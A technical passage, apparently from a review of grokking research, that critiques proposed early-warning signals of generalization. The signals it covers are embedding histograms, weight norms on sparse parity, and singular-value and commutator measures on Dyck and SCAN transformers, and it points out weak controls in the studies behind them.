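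The two peaks probably come from waves in the weights. A cosine changes slowly near its highest and lowest points, so its absolute value is above 71% of its maximum for half of each cycle. A row that contains one wave therefore has many values near the two extremes. Because a histogram ignores order, it should show the same peaks for multiplication even if the row is not reordered by discrete logarithm, although Salah and Yevick tested only addition. But a row that adds up several waves would lose the two peaks, so the method might not work for the standard transformer.

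Salah and Yevick propose using the peaks to predict grokking. As evidence, they report that when they froze the embedding, its values stayed normally distributed and the network did not grok. This is a weak control, because a frozen embedding can't form peaks whether or not the network generalizes. A better control would be a network that can change its embedding and still fails to grok. The result also doesn't hold in general, since Furuta and colleagues report that their transformers grokked elementary arithmetic with a frozen random embedding. In such a network, every measure of the embedding would stay constant while test accuracy rose to 100%.

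### The norm on sparse parity

Truong and colleagues tested the weight norm on sparse parity, a task without Fourier structure in which a few relevant bits decide the answer. They trained an MLP with no embedding or normalization. As in modular addition, the norm at grokking depended on weight decay and hardly at all on the learning rate. Varying the learning rate fourfold changed the norm by about 3% and the grokking time by a factor of about four.

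Two other results from modular addition did not carry over to sparse parity. In modular addition, the norm at grokking varied by only 1–2% as the share of training pairs doubled, but in sparse parity it drifted with the amount of data. In sparse parity, weaker weight decay could also reproduce any effect of holding the norm high. Truong and colleagues suggest that parity has many general solutions with a range of norms, while modular addition has nearly one, but they did not test this. Using the norm on sparse parity would therefore require earlier runs with the same amount of training data, as well as the same architecture and weight decay.

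### Singular values on brackets and commands

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tests measures of the weights on two tasks that are not arithmetic. In Dyck, a transformer reads a sequence of brackets and predicts how deeply nested each position is, after training on only 50 sequences. In SCAN, it turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The preprint tracks the gap between the two largest singular values of the query matrix W_Q, with three seeds per task:

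| Task | Steps at which the runs grokked | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Gap without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 600, 1,000 and 1,400 | 0.03 | up to 1.89 | 0.03–0.14 |
| SCAN | 2,500, 3,000 and 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.19–0.62 | 0.003–0.033 |

Most of this growth came after the networks grokked. In one Dyck run, the largest singular value was 1.24 at step 20,000, and the next was below 0.001, so the matrix acted along a single direction. The preprint concludes that weight decay opens the gap in a network that has already generalized. In the same author's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the gap opened before grokking, so the order depends on the task.

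The runs without weight decay, none of which grokked, can't show whether the gap is specific to grokking, because weight decay itself compresses the matrices. A better control would be a network trained with the same weight decay that memorized the training data but failed to generalize.

Another of the preprint's measures, the matrix commutator, did move early. It is the size of the difference between W_Q W_K and W_K W_Q, where W_K is the key matrix, and it is zero if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In all six grokking runs it fell during training, with a pause or small peak that came no later than grokking. But the pause came at step 600 in all three Dyck runs and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs, although the runs grokked at different times. The timing of the pause therefore seems to follow the course of training more than the approach of generalization, much like the IPR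 alarm in modular arithmetic, although checkpoints 200 to 500 steps apart may hide small differences. The commutator also falls whenever the weights shrink, since halving both matrices cuts it to a quarter.

The preprint also computes measures from a series of saved checkpoints. One is the share of the weights' movement since the start of training that lies along one main direction. In one Dyck run, this share peaked at step 600 and then fell, which the preprint counts as a lead of 2,300 steps over grokking at step 2,900. That grokking step requires three checks in a row at 98% accuracy. By the 95% threshold that the preprint uses for the singular values, the run with the same seed and learning rate grokked at step 600, so the lead disappears. On SCAN, the share kept rising through grokking and beyond, so waiting for it to fall would have meant missing the transition.

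Another measure uses only the last few changes in the attention weights between checkpoints, three on Dyck and five on SCAN. It is the gap between the second- and third-largest squared singular values of the matrix of these changes. By the grokking step, this gap had fallen from an earlier peak by a factor of 4.5 to 50 in all six grokking runs. This shows that the fall accompanies generalization, but because the comparison is made at the grokking step, it doesn't show how early an observer would notice the fall.
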